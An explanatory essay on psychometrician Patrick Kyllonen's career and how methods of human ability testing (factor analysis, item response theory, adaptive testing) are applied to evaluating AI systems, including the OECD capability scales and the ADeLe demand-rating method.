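# Patrick Kyllonen and the use of human ability measurement to evaluate AI

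## Kyllonen's research on human abilities, from the Air Force laboratories to ETS

Patrick C. Kyllonen is a psychometrician, who uses tests to measure mental abilities and traits. He works at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in Princeton, New Jersey, which runs the Graduate Record Examination. He has studied people for most of his career, but since 2021 he has also written about artificial intelligence. He first wrote a chapter for the OECD, and later joined 25 co-authors on a 2026 *Nature* paper on ADeLe, a method for rating what tasks demand of AI systems.

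Kyllonen's move into AI makes sense because AI evaluation faces a problem that psychometrics developed largely to deal with. Developers mostly judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems, and report the share that a system answers correctly. That share depends on the questions as well as the system, so an easier set would raise it. Schools and armies had the same problem long ago when they tested people.

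Kyllonen took his first degree at St. John's University in New York and his doctorate at Stanford, according to ETS's profile *Patrick C. Kyllonen*. In the late 1980s he began working on the Learning Abilities Measurement Program (LAMP), a basic research project at the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas. His main collaborator there was Raymond Christal. His address in early 1988 was the University of Georgia, but the title page of *Role of Cognitive Factors in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, which he and Woltz published in January 1990, gave only the laboratory's address.

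At ETS he turned to qualities that ordinary aptitude tests leave out. *Assessing Character* (Martin, 2013) introduced him as director of ETS's New Constructs Center. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. He also directed the Center for Academic and Workforce Readiness and Success, according to GBSN, a network of business schools. His present title is Distinguished Presidential Appointee, and Salzburg Global's biography *Patrick Kyllonen*, updated in December 2025, also calls him a senior research director.

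### Inferring abilities from test scores

Psychologists cannot observe reasoning ability directly, so they infer it from people's answers to items, the individual questions or problems in a test. The inference starts from the fact that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, which Burgoyne (2025) defines as the positive correlations among broad cognitive abilities.

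Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, developed factor analysis at the start of the twentieth century to summarise such correlations. In its simplest form, the method assumes one unobserved factor behind all the tests. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. If the observed correlations differ from these products, the analyst adds more factors, such as one shared only by the verbal tests.

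Researchers disagreed for decades about how many factors make up human ability. Spearman argued for one general ability, which he called *g*. Louis Thurstone counted eight to eleven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford 120 or more. *Individual Differences*, an encyclopedia entry by Kyllonen, Gitomer and colleagues, recalls that researchers still had to pick a side in the 1980s. Arranging the abilities in a hierarchy resolved the dispute. John Carroll's version has about 67 narrow abilities, such as memory span, at the bottom, eight broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. The National Research Council's *Fluid Intelligence, Working Memory Capacity, Executive Attention, and Inhibitory Control* (2015) recounts how Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn had meanwhile separated fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve novel problems, from crystallized intelligence, which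 comes from learning and culture. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines the two schemes, with fluid and crystallized ability among the broad factors in the middle layer.

Factors summarise differences among the people tested. If everyone in a sample had exactly the same vocabulary, vocabulary scores would correlate with nothing and no verbal factor would appear, even though everyone could read. The structure that psychologists find in human adults therefore describes human adults, and another population might have a different one. The label *g* names a pattern in the scores but does not identify the mental processes that produce it, which Kyllonen and Christal set out to do.

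### Working memory and reasoning

Kyllonen and Christal (1988) wrote in *Cognitive Modeling of Learning Abilities* that aptitude tests of the 1980s predicted performance no better than those available shortly after the Second World War. They thought one reason was that cognitive psychologists had spent a decade analyzing existing tests. Even if this work fully succeeded, it would yield new tests only as valid as the old ones. LAMP would instead start from a theory of how people learn.

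The theory attributed differences in learning to four sources: processing speed, processing capacity, conceptual knowledge, and procedural and strategic skill. Any task requires certain knowledge and skills, and processing speed and capacity determine how well a learner can use them. Kyllonen and Christal expected the framework to be useful for task analysis too, though they had not yet widely used it that way.

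To isolate the speed of individual mental processes, Kyllonen and Christal gave people a series of timed tasks, each adding one step to the one before: reacting to a signal, choosing between responses, judging whether two words looked the same, then whether they had the same name, then whether they had the same meaning. Subtracting the time for one task from the time for the next gives the duration of the added step. This works only if a step takes equally long wherever it occurs. They doubted that it always does, so they ran a second statistical model with a different assumption and trusted only the relationships that appeared in both. The speed of searching for meanings correlated at 0.30 to 0.50 with success in learning word pairs, but only when learners had between half a second and two seconds to study each pair.

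Working memory capacity proved far more important. Working memory, as the British psychologist Alan Baddeley defined it, holds information in mind while a person works on it. One LAMP test that requires this is alphabet recoding. In an example from Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, the computer briefly shows the letters H, N and C and then the instruction "Add 4", and the right answer is L, R, G. Counting four letters ahead is easy, but it is hard to remember L while working out R, and then both while working out G.

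Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, compared tests of working memory with standard tests of reasoning in four studies of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people, most or all of them Air Force recruits. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor and then estimates how the factors correlate. The working-memory and reasoning factors correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, which means they shared 64 to 81 per cent of their variance (the square of the correlation).

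Kyllonen and Christal had good reason to put a question mark in their title. A correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variance unshared, and they also found that reasoning correlated comparatively highly with general knowledge, while working memory did so with processing speed. In the encyclopedia entry, Kyllonen and colleagues nevertheless went further, writing that several studies had shown working-memory capacity to be indistinguishable from *g* and hence the primary ability behind learning and performance. They also reported the psychologist Ian Deary's objection that this merely gives Spearman's *g* a more contemporary name.

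In 2005 Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle challenged the near-identity with a meta-analysis. They pooled correlations between individual working-memory tasks and measures of cognitive ability, and concluded that working memory shares less than 25 per cent of its variance with general intelligence or with reasoning, a correlation below 0.5. Groups led by Michael Kane and Klaus Oberauer each published a reply. Oberauer's group argued that methodological shortcomings and biases had made the figure too low, and found a very high correlation when they reanalysed the same data. They still thought working memory was distinct from both intelligence and reasoning, though it helps to explain the former and strongly predicts the latter. Beier answered both groups in *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*, conceding some points and contesting others.

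Some of the difference between these numbers probably arises because some are correlations between tasks and others are correlations between factors. If a memory task and a reasoning task each have a loading of 0.7 on their own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.85, the tasks will correlate at only 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.42. Researchers can therefore seem to contradict each other even when they all report their results correctly. Factors are the better guide to an ability, since no single task measures only working memory.

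Time limits also affect what a reasoning test measures. The psychologist Adam Chuderski reviewed 26 studies that used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern, and found that scores correlated more strongly with working memory when time was short. He then tested 1,377 people. Scientific American reports that working memory explained all of the variance in fluid reasoning among those who had 20 minutes, and 38 per cent among those who had 60. It is also not settled whether working memory causes good reasoning. If it did so by letting people hold more partial solutions in mind, the correlation should grow as Raven's items demand more capacity, but psychologists who tested this in 2019 found no such increase.

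Air Force researchers eventually compared the LAMP tests with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which the American military uses to select recruits and assign them to jobs. The LAMP tests added about 20 per cent unique valid variance in predicting two measures of learning. However, the tests and the learning tasks used similar methods, which may have inflated the result.

### Item response theory

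Factor analysis works on whole tests. To say what will happen when one person meets one item, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the person's ability and the item's properties. A common version has three parameters for each item:

P = c + (1 − c)σ[a(θ − b)]

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance that someone with very little ability guesses right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

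A person with ability θ = 1 has a probability of about 0.80 of correctly answering a four-option question with b = 0, a = 1 and c = 0.25, because σ(1) is about 0.73 and P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73. A person with θ = −1 has a probability of about 0.45 on the same question. If the discrimination were 2 instead of 1, the probabilities would be about 0.91 and 0.34, so the question would separate the two people better. When guessing is impossible (c = 0), a person's ability is the difficulty of a question they have exactly a 50% chance of answering correctly.

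Because the model separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the items, two people can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores. Computerised tests use this to choose harder or easier items as the examinee goes along. But the separation is limited, because ability is still a population-based measure, one whose values depend on who else took the test. Psychometricians estimate difficulties from many people's answers, and they usually set the scale's zero at that group's average and its unit at the group's standard deviation. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average.

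### Predicting difficulty from what an item requires

The difficulty b in an IRT model is only a number. It records that people find an item hard and gives no reason. In 1973 the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed a model that supplies one, the linear logistic test model. It makes difficulty a weighted sum of the item's features:

b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is the amount of a feature in the item, and each w is how much that feature adds to difficulty. Raven's matrices suit this approach because a handful of rules covers all the items, and the harder ones combine several rules. Suppose, with invented weights, that a matrix starts at −1.5, each rule adds 0.8, and having to rotate a figure adds 0.5. An item with two rules and no rotation then has a difficulty of 0.1, and one with three rules and a rotation has a difficulty of 1.4. Fischer's model leaves out guessing and gives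 all items the same discrimination. Under this model, a person of ability 1 has about a 71 per cent chance of solving the first item and a 40 per cent chance of solving the second.

Someone who understands the task first codes every item for its features, and the analyst then estimates the weights of those features from people's answers. The model can then predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has yet attempted. This relies on the strong assumption that the listed features account for difficulty completely and simply add up. Real items rarely meet that assumption, and later versions of the model include an error term for what the features miss.

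Kyllonen and colleagues counted this kind of prediction among the main advantages of explaining abilities by mental processes, and credited the psychologist Susan Embretson with demonstrating it. It can also save testing organisations money. A single item can cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars to develop, partly because it has to be tried out on people first. If a computer can generate items from a specification that determines their difficulty, much of that trial becomes unnecessary.

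Kyllonen helped organise the field around this idea. He and the psychologist Sidney Irvine edited *Item Generation for Test Development* (Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002), the proceedings of a symposium held at ETS. According to the book's library record, his former Air Force laboratory and ETS, his new employer, organised the symposium together. Several chapters deal with predicting difficulty, including one on analytical reasoning problems and one on quantitative reasoning items, and Embretson wrote on generating abstract reasoning items from cognitive theory. Kyllonen's own chapter concerns testing the same people repeatedly, where a fixed set of questions soon fails because examinees remember them.

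This research is a precedent for rating tasks by their demands. Researchers use expert judgment or rules to describe what an item requires, then use that description to predict who will succeed on it. The research also ran early into a problem that any such rating faces, which is that the same task can demand more of one person than of another. Expert chess players recall positions from real games far better than novices do, but no better when the pieces are placed at random. Real positions are easier for experts to remember because they can group many pieces into a few familiar patterns. Kyllonen and colleagues cite this finding in support of a rival view of ability, in which capacity and speed depend on knowledge built up over years. If that view is even partly right, the number of pieces on the board measures the demand on memory only for people who know about the same amount of chess.

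## Kyllonen's case for testing machines with the methods of human testing, 2021 to 2025

Kyllonen first applied these ideas to AI in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* (2021), a chapter he wrote alone for the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The chapter is part of the AI and the Future of Skills project, which compares AI with the abilities people use at work so that governments can anticipate changes in jobs and schooling.

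### Which human abilities to look for in machines

The result of testing a machine's intelligence depends on which tasks are included, so the selection needs a justification. Kyllonen argued that research on human abilities provides one. Carroll had reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of testing, and the rival models from this research largely agree on eight to ten broad abilities, which form the middle layer of the CHC model. Kyllonen wanted a list that was comprehensive but short enough to use. The broad abilities suit that purpose better than the 80 or so narrow ones beneath them, and psychologists already know which tests measure the broad abilities well.

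Kyllonen accepted that the CHC model was open to criticism. Its critics say it includes too many abilities on too little evidence and neglects the general factor, which accounts for 30 to 70 per cent of the differences between people on any test. He concluded only that the model may be good enough for the purpose.

Kyllonen would leave several human abilities out of the testing of machines. Tests of processing speed mostly time people on easy questions, such as whether two words are synonyms, so they would add little to what is known about a machine. He suspected that the memory factor reflects skill at arbitrary tasks devised by psychologists, such as recalling lists of words, and technology has made that skill less necessary. Working memory, the subject of his Air Force research, correlates so highly with fluid intelligence that he saw no need for a separate memory test. He regarded hearing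 as more perceptual than cognitive, and thought motor and other sensory abilities less central to the project. Leaving out motor ability is the hardest choice to defend, because the chapter also covers robotics and, as he noted, many jobs depend on motor ability. He would keep fluid and crystallized intelligence, spatial ability, and a retrieval factor that includes creativity.

He would also add two abilities. The first is emotional intelligence, which only became a research topic in 1993, too late for Carroll's survey. Kyllonen would measure it only by performance on tests, not by ratings. In one such test, people judge what a man most likely feels when he is good with appliances but cannot get his new phone to work. When psychologists gave people tests of this kind alongside ordinary cognitive tests, they found a separate emotional factor. The second is collaboration and communication,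 because teamwork will probably be especially valuable in the future economy. Some teams outperform others across very different tasks, and the individual abilities of their members do not explain why. Kyllonen was unsure whether anyone could set up a test of collaboration for a machine, but he suggested looking at group decisions in which each member knows something the others do not.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also drew on psychometrics, but he recommended that tests of an AI system's flexibility ignore crystallized abilities and concentrate on the capacity to acquire new skills. He also warned that developers can solve the tasks in a human intelligence test themselves and write the solution into a program. Kyllonen kept crystallized abilities such as vocabulary and reading comprehension on his list. Both choices make sense, since Chollet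 wanted to measure general intelligence and the OECD wanted to know what work machines can do. For the OECD's purpose, it matters less whether a system works out an answer or has already learned it.

Kyllonen pointed to O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of more than 950 occupations, to show that an abilities framework is practical. Eight analysts rate each occupation on 52 abilities, judging how important each ability is to the job and what level the job requires. The cognitive abilities largely match the CHC model. Kyllonen reasoned that if analysts can rate jobs this way, they could potentially rate machines too. The precedent is only partial, because analysts who rate a job can assume a human will do it. A person who reasons well enough to be an accountant can almost certainly read an invoice, but a machine with the same rating for reasoning may not be able to.

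### Three ways a test can mislead

Kyllonen thought the vocabulary of human testing would help in evaluating AI, even where human and machine abilities differ. He used human examples to explain three concepts, all of which also describe common faults in AI benchmarks.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores from something other than the construct. A maths test has this fault if some pupils fail because they cannot see the diagrams. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, may likewise solve a maths problem but lose the mark for not putting the answer in the required format. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that 21 per cent of the LLM benchmarks they reviewed require structured formats that can be difficult in themselves. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how benchmarks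 of reasoning, comprehension and refusal ranked 53 models. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

Teaching to the test means training on incidental features of a test, which raises the score without raising the ability. It shows when a test-taker does much better on one test than on related ones. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the benchmark questions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, LLMs scored significantly lower when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the training text included the benchmark questions.

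Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test covers only part of what it is meant to measure, as a vocabulary test covers only part of verbal ability. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test AI. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A system's score on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

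The same review suggests that developers seldom guard against these faults. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The sample excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent came with any evidence that they measured the intended construct, and only 16 per cent with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even allowing for that disagreement, 16 per cent is low for statistics that test publishers would consider a basic requirement.

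### The OECD's capability scales

In its 2021 volume, the OECD thanked Kyllonen as one of the project's five "critical friends". It later named him among the experts who developed its AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales released in beta on 3 June 2025. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, another of those experts, also worked on ADeLe.

The nine scales are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts placed the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other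 five.

The scales follow Kyllonen's general approach but not his list, since they include memory and motor skills. They also lack the large stock of proven tests that had attracted him to human abilities as a basis. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that tests with comparable results for people and AI do not yet exist in many areas, so experts filled the gaps with judgment. Their judgments are not always consistent. On the knowledge scale, AI stops hallucinating, or making up facts, only at level 5, yet on the metacognition scale it can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3.

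The ratings are two years old and describe systems such as GPT-4o and a preview of OpenAI's o1. AI has advanced a great deal since then. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 but does not seem to have published one by December. Instead, the OECD (2026) mapped the scales to occupations in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a comparison much like the one Kyllonen had in mind when he cited O\*NET. Office and administrative support jobs came closest to what AI can do, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

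### Adaptive testing

Kyllonen and seven co-authors returned to the subject at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they proposed replacing fixed benchmarks with adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the previous answers. One reason is that running a single LLM through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 hours of processor time or $10,000 in fees.

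The testers first collect many AI models' answers to the whole benchmark. They then estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing values by finding those that make the answers most probable under the three-parameter IRT model. Human answers would be unsuitable because problems that are hard for people can be trivial for LLMs, and LLMs have sometimes failed at problems that are easy for people, such as whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger.

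The test of a new model starts from a rough estimate of its ability, θ. The computer looks for the item that would reveal most about a model of that ability, as measured by Fisher information:

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / [P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]

P is the probability of a correct answer, and P′ is the rate at which it rises with ability. If guessing is impossible, the formula simplifies to a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. Suppose the current ability estimate is 0. An item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has an information value of 0.25. If its discrimination were 2, the value would be 1. An item with discrimination 2 but difficulty 2 has a value of only 0.07, because the model will almost certainly get it wrong.

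After each answer, the computer re-estimates ability as the value of θ that makes all the answers so far most probable. For example, if guessing is impossible and a model solves an item of difficulty 0 but fails an equally discriminating item of difficulty 1, the estimate is 0.5. The computer then chooses the next item to suit that estimate.

Zhuang and colleagues do not give a rule for when to stop testing. Human tests usually end after a fixed number of items or once the estimate is precise enough. The estimate's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes about 25 items that each provide 1 unit of information, or 100 items that each provide 0.25.

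The share of items needed varies a good deal from one experiment to another. Zhuang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 50 items out of nearly 1,000 reproduced a benchmark's ranking of systems with a correlation of 0.9. In their own simulation, adaptive testing needed at most 20 per cent of the items to match the accuracy of a random selection. But simulated models answer as the IRT model predicts, which real models may not do. With real answers from 20 LLMs to a mathematics benchmark, the researchers needed about 60 per cent of the items to get the best agreement with the full ranking. Someone also has to pay for the complete sets of answers needed to estimate the item properties, unless a public leaderboard already provides them.

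IRT can also help find faulty items. In SQuAD, a reading benchmark, the item with the most negative discrimination, meaning that better systems were more likely to fail it, turned out to have an annotation error. Estimated difficulty is less useful for this purpose. Zhuang and colleagues present a GSM8K problem with an estimated difficulty of about 5, which they attribute to the many precise steps it requires. In the problem, a man who runs a 900-watt air conditioner for eight hours a day cuts its daily use by five hours. He would save 4.5 kilowatt-hours a day, or 135 in 30 days. The answer key has 81, which would be right if he had cut its use *to* five hours. The item probably looks so hard because models that solve it correctly get no credit, and its discrimination of about 1 does not suggest an error.

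Zhuang and colleagues suggest detecting contamination by looking for models that solve hard items but fail easy ones. They also put answers or hints for half the items in three benchmarks into the models' prompts, and the estimated guessing values of those items were significantly higher. Contamination through training data may be harder to spot, because an item that every model in the initial sample had seen might just look easy.

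Zhuang and colleagues say little about opposing views. They expect resistance because adaptive testing breaks with long-standing practice, and note that adaptive tests for people were also controversial before they became widely accepted. They also concede that psychometric principles may not fully apply to AI, which might need its own "machine psychometrics". They reply that complex AI systems need finer-grained evaluation regardless, which may well be true but does not show that human testing methods can provide it.

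### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a test validated on people may measure something else in an LLM, or nothing at all. They compare this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychometricians calibrate a test on a particular population, so the item properties may be wrong for LLMs. The construct may not apply to LLMs either, because psychologists derived it from how people behave.

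Scores from two groups are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait being measured have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A reasoning test would fail this condition if LLMs lost marks for formatting and people who reason equally well did not.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. In a human sample, open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variance in agreement with the statement that one is inventive and finds clever ways to do things (a loading of 0.60). For GPT-4, it explained about 6 per cent (a loading of 0.25). This is good evidence against using that questionnaire on GPT-4, but it is less relevant to Kyllonen's proposal, because personality is not an ability and 100 runs of one model are not much like 100 different people. Sühr and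 colleagues acknowledge that treating an LLM as a population is disputable.

In 2021 Kyllonen listed measurement invariance among the concepts that might help clarify machine intelligence, but he did not test for it. The adaptive testing he and his co-authors propose avoids part of the problem because they estimate item properties from AI models' answers. They defend putting many models on one scale by appealing to "universal laws": most LLMs share the same basic architecture, learn by predicting the next piece of text and train on overlapping data, so their performance is regular enough to predict. They cite a study that explained over 95 per cent of the variation in LLMs' scores on new combinations of models and tasks. But regular scores do not show which ability produced them. Sühr and colleagues point out that benchmark scores may rise together merely because some models had more computing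 power in training.

It is also unclear whether the broad human abilities are distinct in machines. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers on pairs of benchmarks, assuming either one ability for both or a separate ability for each. They scored each set of predictions on how well it ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, less than the 0.016 when both tested reasoning. This does not refute Kyllonen, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and human abilities overlap heavily too. Kyllonen notes that students' scores in different subjects on the OECD's PISA tests correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. But psychologists have other grounds for separating fluid from crystallized intelligence in people, such as fluid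 ability peaking earlier in life. Kyllonen and his co-authors offer no comparable evidence for machines.

Calibrating a test on AI models also makes scores depend on which models are in the sample, and there is no agreement on which ones belong there. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a very few. If testers recalibrate the scale with stronger models, an older model's score falls even though the model has not changed. The score also doesn't show how the model compares with people, which the OECD wanted to know. Kyllonen and his co-authors on ADeLe reject population-based measures.

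## How the ADeLe scales of 2025 measure tasks and AI systems

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) has a rater judge how much of each of 18 abilities an item demands, instead of calibrating the items on a sample of AI models. A system's results on the rated items then show the level of demand it can usually handle. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues first described the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and Zhou and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026.

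ADeLe keeps an item's demands separate, whereas its closest precedent, the linear logistic test model, adds them up into a single difficulty. ADeLe also gives each system an ability profile, with one estimate for each scale.

The two authors from ETS are Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu, who also worked with him on adaptive testing. The list of abilities originated with Hernández-Orallo, and five other authors supplied the human ratings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* credits Cambridge with leading the work, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents it as a project of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València.

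### The 18 scales

In 2021 Kyllonen proposed taking the list of abilities from research on people. Hernández-Orallo was more wary of this in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in the same OECD volume, because such research may treat two different things as one ability merely because they go together in humans. For this reason, he and Karina Vold had drawn up a list of 14 abilities in 2019 by merging the broad human abilities of the CHC model with topics from research on animal cognition and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This criterion suits machines better, but it depends on judgment, so Carroll's 460 datasets support the list only indirectly.

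ADeLe uses seven of the 14 abilities. Zhou and colleagues wanted abilities that apply to text, so they dropped vision, hearing and movement, along with memory, planning, communication and emotional self-control. They then split some of the remaining seven to get 11 cognitive scales. Working memory has no scale because they do not consider it informative about AI. Kyllonen also left it out in 2021. But he wanted to test emotional intelligence and collaboration, which ADeLe covers only partly, under mind modelling.

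| Group | Scale | What an item may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in the information given |
| Cognitive | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text or other meaningful content |
| Cognitive | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Cognitive | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and generalising from examples |
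| Cognitive | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking |
| Cognitive | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
| Cognitive | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel |
| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | Applying rules and drawing conclusions |
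| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Cognitive | Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic and computer science |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields |
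| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, philosophy and similar fields |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | Coping with an item unlike those in books, tests or websites |
| Extraneous | Volume | Getting through a long task, rated by the logarithm of the time a competent person needs |

The scales include atypicality because of contamination, and volume because ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, though each requires the same arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record each item's unguessability, the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. A question with four options has an unguessability of 75. They do not count unguessability as a demand, because it describes the format of the question.

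### What a level means

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and the levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three examples for each level. Zhou and colleagues used human success rates to keep the scales comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item of level l, or one in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They worked out this rule for the knowledge scales, whose five levels roughly match the stages of education from elementary to graduate school, and then extended it to the other scales.

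The preprint also formally defines an item's level as the *highest* number l for which at least 95 per cent of samples of 10^l people include someone who solves the item. "Highest" appears to be a slip, because a larger sample is always more likely to include such a person, so there is no highest number. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe the same criterion without "highest" or "lowest".

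The word "lowest" makes the definition agree with the rule of thumb. If a share p of people can solve an item, the chance that at least one person in a sample of n solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance reaches 95 per cent for a sample of 10 when p is about 26 per cent, and for a sample of 100 when p is about 3 per cent. Level 2 therefore covers items that between about 3 and 26 per cent of people can solve, a range that includes one in 10.

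Many of the examples do not fit these rates. One level 2 task in verbal comprehension is to say why Sarah took her umbrella, after reading that she saw dark clouds and grabbed it. Far more than one person in 10 can do that. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne task may be level 4 in mind modelling. Solving it requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Psychologists use this task with young children, yet level 4 implies that only one person in 1,000 would succeed. The levels may well be in the right order within each scale, but more people can probably do a level 3 task in comprehension than a level 3 task in natural science.

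### Rating the items

The items come from 20 existing benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75 per cent, and took up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks. They kept 16,108 items after discarding more than a quarter, mainly because GPT-4o judged the question or its answer key to be faulty, or because two AI graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

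GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, also did the rating. For each item and scale, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. One question about a 58-year-old man got a 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for social science. The whole set required 289,944 ratings. Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating the whole set would have taken them roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

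To check GPT-4o's ratings, five co-authors (Yitian Huang, Yael Moros-Daval, Lexin Zhou, Qinlin Zhao and Seraphina Zhang) rated 50 items on each scale, 900 in all. Three of them rated each item independently. They then discussed any ratings that differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Before the discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

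Zhou and colleagues call the GPT-4o figures Spearman correlations in one passage of the preprint, but label them r_WG elsewhere in it and in the *Nature* supplement. The label matters because a Spearman correlation shows whether two raters put the items in the same order, while r_WG shows how close their ratings of the same item are:

r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings an item received, and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose levels at random, about 2.9 for six levels. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5 and so score 0.83. An average of 0.86 is good by the usual standard of 0.7, but GPT-4o could still be a level off quite often. By the rule of thumb, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people can solve the item.

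Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated some items two or more levels higher than the humans did, but none that far below. Other AI raters produced similar results, with an average agreement of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All five human raters co-wrote the paper, so the check is only weak evidence that outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way.

### From ratings to abilities

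A system may fail a chemistry item because of the mathematics in it. To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. The question about the 58-year-old man counts towards applied science at level 5 but not towards natural science at level 4. They then calculate the share of items solved at each level and fit a logistic curve:

P(l) = σ[k(a − l)]

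Here P(l) is the chance of solving an item of level l, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the system's ability. When l equals a, the chance is 50 per cent, so a system with an ability of 4 solves about half the items at level 4.

Using only items that make a single demand would be cleaner, but few exist. An item rated 4 for both natural science and logical reasoning counts towards both curves, so poor reasoning can lower the estimate of a system's scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that their estimates depend on how the demands are correlated across the items.

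One example of a full estimate is the natural science ability of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. Of the 16,108 items, 3,785 qualify for this estimate, and Llama solves 62 per cent of them. The curve of its success rate against item level crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3, which is its ability score. If the set included each of the 699 level 5 items five hundred times, Llama's overall accuracy would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

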